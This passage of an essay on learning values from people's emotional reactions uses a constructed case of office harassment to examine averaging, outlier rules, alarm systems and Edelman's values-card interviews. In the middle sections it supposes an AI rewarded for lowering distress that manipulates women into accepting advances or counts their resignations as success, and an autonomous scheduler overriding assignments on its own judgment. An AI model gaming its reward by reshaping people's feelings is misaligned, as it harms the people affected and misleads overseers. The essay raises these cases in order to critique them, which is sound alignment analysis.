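The targets report 6 and everyone else reports 2. If targets make up 5 per cent of the raters, the average is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.2, which is only 0.2 above what everyone else reports. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the average would still be 2.2. The targets' own ratings are 4 points higher than everyone else's, but the researchers can see this only if they separate the two groups before averaging, which means they must already suspect that being a target matters.

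Some common ways of cleaning data would make things worse. The standard deviation of these ratings is about 0.87, so a target's 6 is more than four standard deviations above the average. Analysts often discard anything beyond three as a probable error, which here would remove every target's rating and keep all the others. Real ratings vary more, so the rule would remove fewer of the targets' ratings. Mazeika and colleagues' rule of keeping only comparisons on which eight of nine workers agreed would have a similar effect. Nine raters picked at random would include at most one target about 93 per cent of the time, and the rule would then preserve the view that nothing much was wrong.

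In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017), Railton's best-known critic on this subject, raises the same problem about people. He agrees that feelings can embody sophisticated learning, but says that good intuitions require representative data and feedback that matches the values we hold. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be badly prepared for ice fishing in Manitoba. A learner trained mostly on bystanders' ratings may be similarly unprepared to predict how a target will feel. Greene is most worried about moral disputes between groups, where each group's training may just reinforce its own reactions. This describes an office where the men think something is a joke and the women don't.

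The feedback also fails in the example, even with perfectly representative data. Suppose the company tells its managers that secretaries will no longer collect their dry cleaning. The named features of the change, a small errand and a short walk, predict a distress rating of 2, but the managers report 6. This 4-point gap between predicted and reported distress is the same size as the targets' gap. To tell the two gaps apart, we need to know whether the managers were entitled to the errands and whether the women were entitled to be left alone, and the distress ratings don't contain that information.

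Looking at who has more power would help in this office, but Huckleberry Finn's father shows that it doesn't work in every case. Varying the details, as with Raquel's anger, would help more. If the targets' distress disappears when the advances are welcome, but the managers' distress remains however politely the secretaries decline, the learner has a way to tell the two kinds of distress apart.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. In an office where advances have gone on for years, the targets may report 2, just as the named features predict. A learner looking only for gaps between reports and predictions would treat this office like one where nobody makes advances.

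### Two ways to get from 6 to 2

Now suppose the developer lets the learner act instead of only observing, and rewards it for each point the targets' distress falls. It could end the advances, perhaps by arranging for the man to work elsewhere. Or it could get the women used to the advances by sending friendly messages, telling them that he is like this with everyone and sharing stories of colleagues who learned to laugh it off. Either course lowers their distress from 6 to 2 and earns a reward of 4. If the system also has to keep costs down, it will probably send the messages, because moving a distinguished professor is expensive.

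*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that preferences partly form through interaction with AI systems. A system that satisfies the preferences people express may be respecting those preferences or may have shaped them, and we can't tell which by measuring only how satisfied people are.

Averaging over everyone makes the incentive worse. Suppose the men making the advances are a tenth of the staff, and ending the advances raises their distress from 2 to 6. The office average would then be 2.4, compared with 2.2 if the system did nothing and 2.0 if it got the women used to the advances. A system that minimised average distress would therefore get the women used to them, or leave the advances alone if it couldn't. If five targets in an office of a hundred resigned, the remaining 95 people would also average 2.0, so losing the women would score as well as having them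 stay and stop minding.

If the developer forbade the system to change how people feel, the system couldn't end the advances, because that changes how people feel too. The rule would also forbid good persuasion, such as helping someone get over a fear of harmless spiders. We object to accustoming the women to the advances because their distress was a fitting response to what the man was doing. To build this into the rules, the developer would have to know which distress is fitting, which the learner was supposed to help determine.

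A partial solution is to judge the results by the reactions of people the system has not influenced. A woman who joined the office last week would presumably still report 6, which would reveal the messages' effect. But her reaction would not help if her school, parents and last employer had already taught her to laugh it off.

### Reactions as an alarm

A safer approach is to give the system no reward for lowering distress, so that it isn't rewarded for making anyone numb. It only flags groups of incidents that upset those involved more than anyone can explain, and people then investigate. They might find a draughty corridor, a manager who misses his errands, or something they don't have a word for. If the system is mistaken, this leads to an unnecessary inquiry instead of a change in how the office works.

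Policymakers already have reason to use feelings this way. Psyche's *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates* argues that emotions can draw attention to ethical considerations that quantitative risk assessments often overlook. Anger among people living near a planned power plant may lead officials to ask who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Officials can ask this without assuming the angriest residents are right. *Unreliable Emotions & Ethical Knowledge* similarly argues that people can form more reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions if they look out for defeaters (reasons to doubt a belief), which is much of an investigator's job.

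Railton's proposals fit the alarm better than the reward. He thinks artificial agents should never be completely sure that their assigned goals are right, so that they can notice when pursuing a goal is causing harm or biased results, and put it on hold or ask for advice. He compares this with three- and four-year-olds, who will resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair. But he wants machines to do more than raise an alarm, because he thinks highly capable agents that can't question their goals are more dangerous than ones that can. A scheduling system that refused to put a secretary on a late shift alone with a particular manager would be using this kind of autonomy. It might also be wrong about the manager, who would have no obvious way to defend himself.

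Railton also doubts that machines should simply align themselves with the values of the people they encounter, since children don't learn ethics that way. A machine aligned with most people in the office would treat the advances as harmless. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that aligning powerful systems with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. An alarm based on distress offers some protection, but only where the victims have not gone numb.

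The alarm's main weakness is that it depends on people to respond to it. An official in 1974 who received a file of flagged incidents could have dismissed them as personal matters. Managers may also respond badly if the company judges them by how often the alarm goes off, because that gives them the incentive to keep it quiet that we removed from the system. They can tell their staff to lighten up, or let it be known that people who report distress don't get promoted. The alarm is likely to work better if the investigators don't answer to those managers and include people in the targets' position, who are more likely to recognise what the targets are describing.

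### What resentment, complaints and resignations add

A rating of 6 means only that someone feels bad. Resentment is more specific, so a learner that could detect it could set aside the draughty corridor, which people dislike but don't normally resent. But it would still flag the managers, who resent losing their errands, and it would miss the women who blame themselves. Resentment is therefore useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first, but the learner shouldn't require it before investigating.

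A complaint can describe what happened even when there is no name for it. Lou Edelman, who worked in the corporate mail room, could tell the personnel office that something was going on that shouldn't be. A language model that compared thousands of such complaints might find that many mention a hand, a closed door and a boss. Unlike a rating, a complaint is also a demand that someone respond. But complaining is often too risky, so a learner that relied on complaints would learn most about people with secure jobs and sympathetic personnel officers.

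Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than complaining, so people seldom do it over something trivial. A series of resignations can also suggest who is responsible. If six women in a row leave the same laboratory, and some of them take worse jobs to get away, the professor is a more likely cause than the pay, though he may just be a demanding boss. The system should therefore count people who leave and keep their distress in the average.

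Learning from people who stay is much harder. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Joe Edelman (2021) imagines a woman who takes a soul-crushing job because her children would otherwise go hungry. He says that if her choice shows any preference, it is for a better situation, not for the job. To find out how far she was choosing by her values, he would ask which other options she had considered. If she was looking for any job that would feed her family, her choice mainly reveals how few options she had. Janet Oestreich, who couldn't afford to leave the boss who pinched her, was in much the same position. A learner that took staying as approval would wrongly conclude that the employees with the least savings were the most content.

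### Asking people what matters to them

After the alarm goes off, someone has to talk to the people involved, and a machine could help with this too. The most developed method is in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They think preferences and slogans are poor guides to what people care about, and they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

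In their process, a chatbot interviews a participant about a hard question, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what the participant pays attention to in such choices and, if they get stuck, asks for a story from their life or about someone they admire. It then turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants later read stories about people who move from one value to another and judge whether those people became wiser. These judgments link the cards into a "moral graph". The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, and 97 per cent arrived at a card.

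The process depends on words but doesn't need an established label for the wrong. Lou Edelman could have produced an excellent card about noticing another person's boundaries and waiting for an invitation before crossing them. So a value learner that uses verbal data need not be limited to wrongs that a society has already named, if somebody asks the right questions.

The method also suggests a way to keep a small group's values from being lost in the average. In 60 of the abortion interviews, participants said that they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, in 22 per cent of those interviews, was "Informed Autonomy". When the researchers ranked values by direct votes, it fell slightly as more people took part. When they used PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, it rose towards the top. PageRank passes support along a chain, so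 if some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, then C also gains from the votes for A. A value that only a few people have learned from experience can therefore reach the top of the ranking, provided that others recognise it as wiser when they see it.

In the constructed office, this might let the 5 per cent persuade the rest, whereas averaging would give their view little weight. But the evidence concerns one value and one question, and men who regard the advances as a joke might not find the women's card wiser than their own. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, so its biases could affect which values seemed wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly where no humans have become wise. Some victims of an unnamed wrong may know more about it than anyone else, but may not yet trust what they know.

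Teaching material from Edelman's course on designing with values starts with feelings. According to Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Emotions, Values, and Wisdom*, anger is a sign that something important to a person is blocked, and confusion is a sign that they lack a conception of something important. An exercise from the same course, *Harvesting Values with a Structured Interview*, has an interviewer begin with an uncomfortable emotion and ask what is worth protecting. If someone says she kept quiet because she might lose her job, the interviewer asks what she would have done if she couldn't lose it. The exercise reminds interviewers that they are trying to put into words something that was probably non-verbal.

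The women in Ithaca did something close to this for one another, and Wood might have got further with such an interviewer than with the Department of Labor. But a manager's dry cleaning can be important to him too. The course says that people should then reconcile what their feelings reveal with their other values. At that stage an honest manager might realise that his errands were never part of a secretary's job, but a less honest one could finish the exercise still resentful.

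Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the data to include people's reasons, because preferences mix values with social pressure, addictions and fads. In a record of preferences alone, the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change of taste. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms. Such a model could treat the targets and the managers differently. A woman who wants to choose who touches her can extend the same right to everyone, but a manager who wants his secretary to run errands for free probably doesn't want to do the same for her.

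Edelman and colleagues admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. It would also create a difficulty for people like Wood, who feel strongly that an act is wrong but can't yet explain why. The more a system requires before counting something as a value, the better it will be at excluding fads and lost privileges, but the more likely it is to exclude these people too. A developer could reduce this problem by storing unexplained reactions separately and using them only to decide whom to interview.

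### A concept or only a pointer?

Suppose a learner meets all four conditions and finds the group of incidents that includes the professor's. At a minimum, it can point people to cases like these, which upset those on the receiving end more than we would expect. People can investigate the cases without knowing what they have in common. A concept of harassment should also let someone see that a joke about a woman's clothes and a hand on her waist may be the same kind of wrong, that a medical examination usually isn't, and that it matters whether she could object without losing her job.

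The learner may have grouped the cases by something more superficial. If all its examples involve typists and closed doors, it may miss a landlord who propositions a tenant, or a female boss who won't leave a male clerk alone. We could test this by changing one detail of a case at a time. If the predicted distress depends on whether the target could safely refuse but not on whether there was a typewriter in the room, the learner is using a distinction that matters morally. It might still be unable to reason with that distinction, for instance to work out that a complaints procedure run by the harasser is useless.

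People also judge cases differently before they can explain why. Railton regularly polls his students about two ways of saving five workers from a runaway trolley. In one, you beckon to a large man, who steps onto the track and is killed as his body stops the trolley. About 60 to 70 per cent say you should not do this. In the other, you wave the five workers off the track, but another man sees you waving, steps onto it and is killed. About 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave. Philosophers have long disagreed about what explains differences like this one.

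Railton then asks students whether they would trust a roommate who had done each of these things. Most would trust a roommate less for beckoning, as they would for pushing a man off a footbridge, while waving mostly makes no difference. He suggests that the students are judging what sort of person would do such a thing. These are informal classroom polls, and the students were stating judgments rather than showing distress. But the polls suggest how a pointer might become more useful. A learner could group the beckoning case with the footbridge case from the students' verdicts alone, and their answers about trust would give it a clue to what the two cases have in common.

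Investigators could do the same with the incidents that set off the alarm. They might ask the women in the office whether they would want a younger sister to work for the man, and the managers whether they would want a son to work as their own secretary. The answers would not name the wrong, but one like "I'd never leave her alone with him" would be a much better start toward naming it than a rating of 6.
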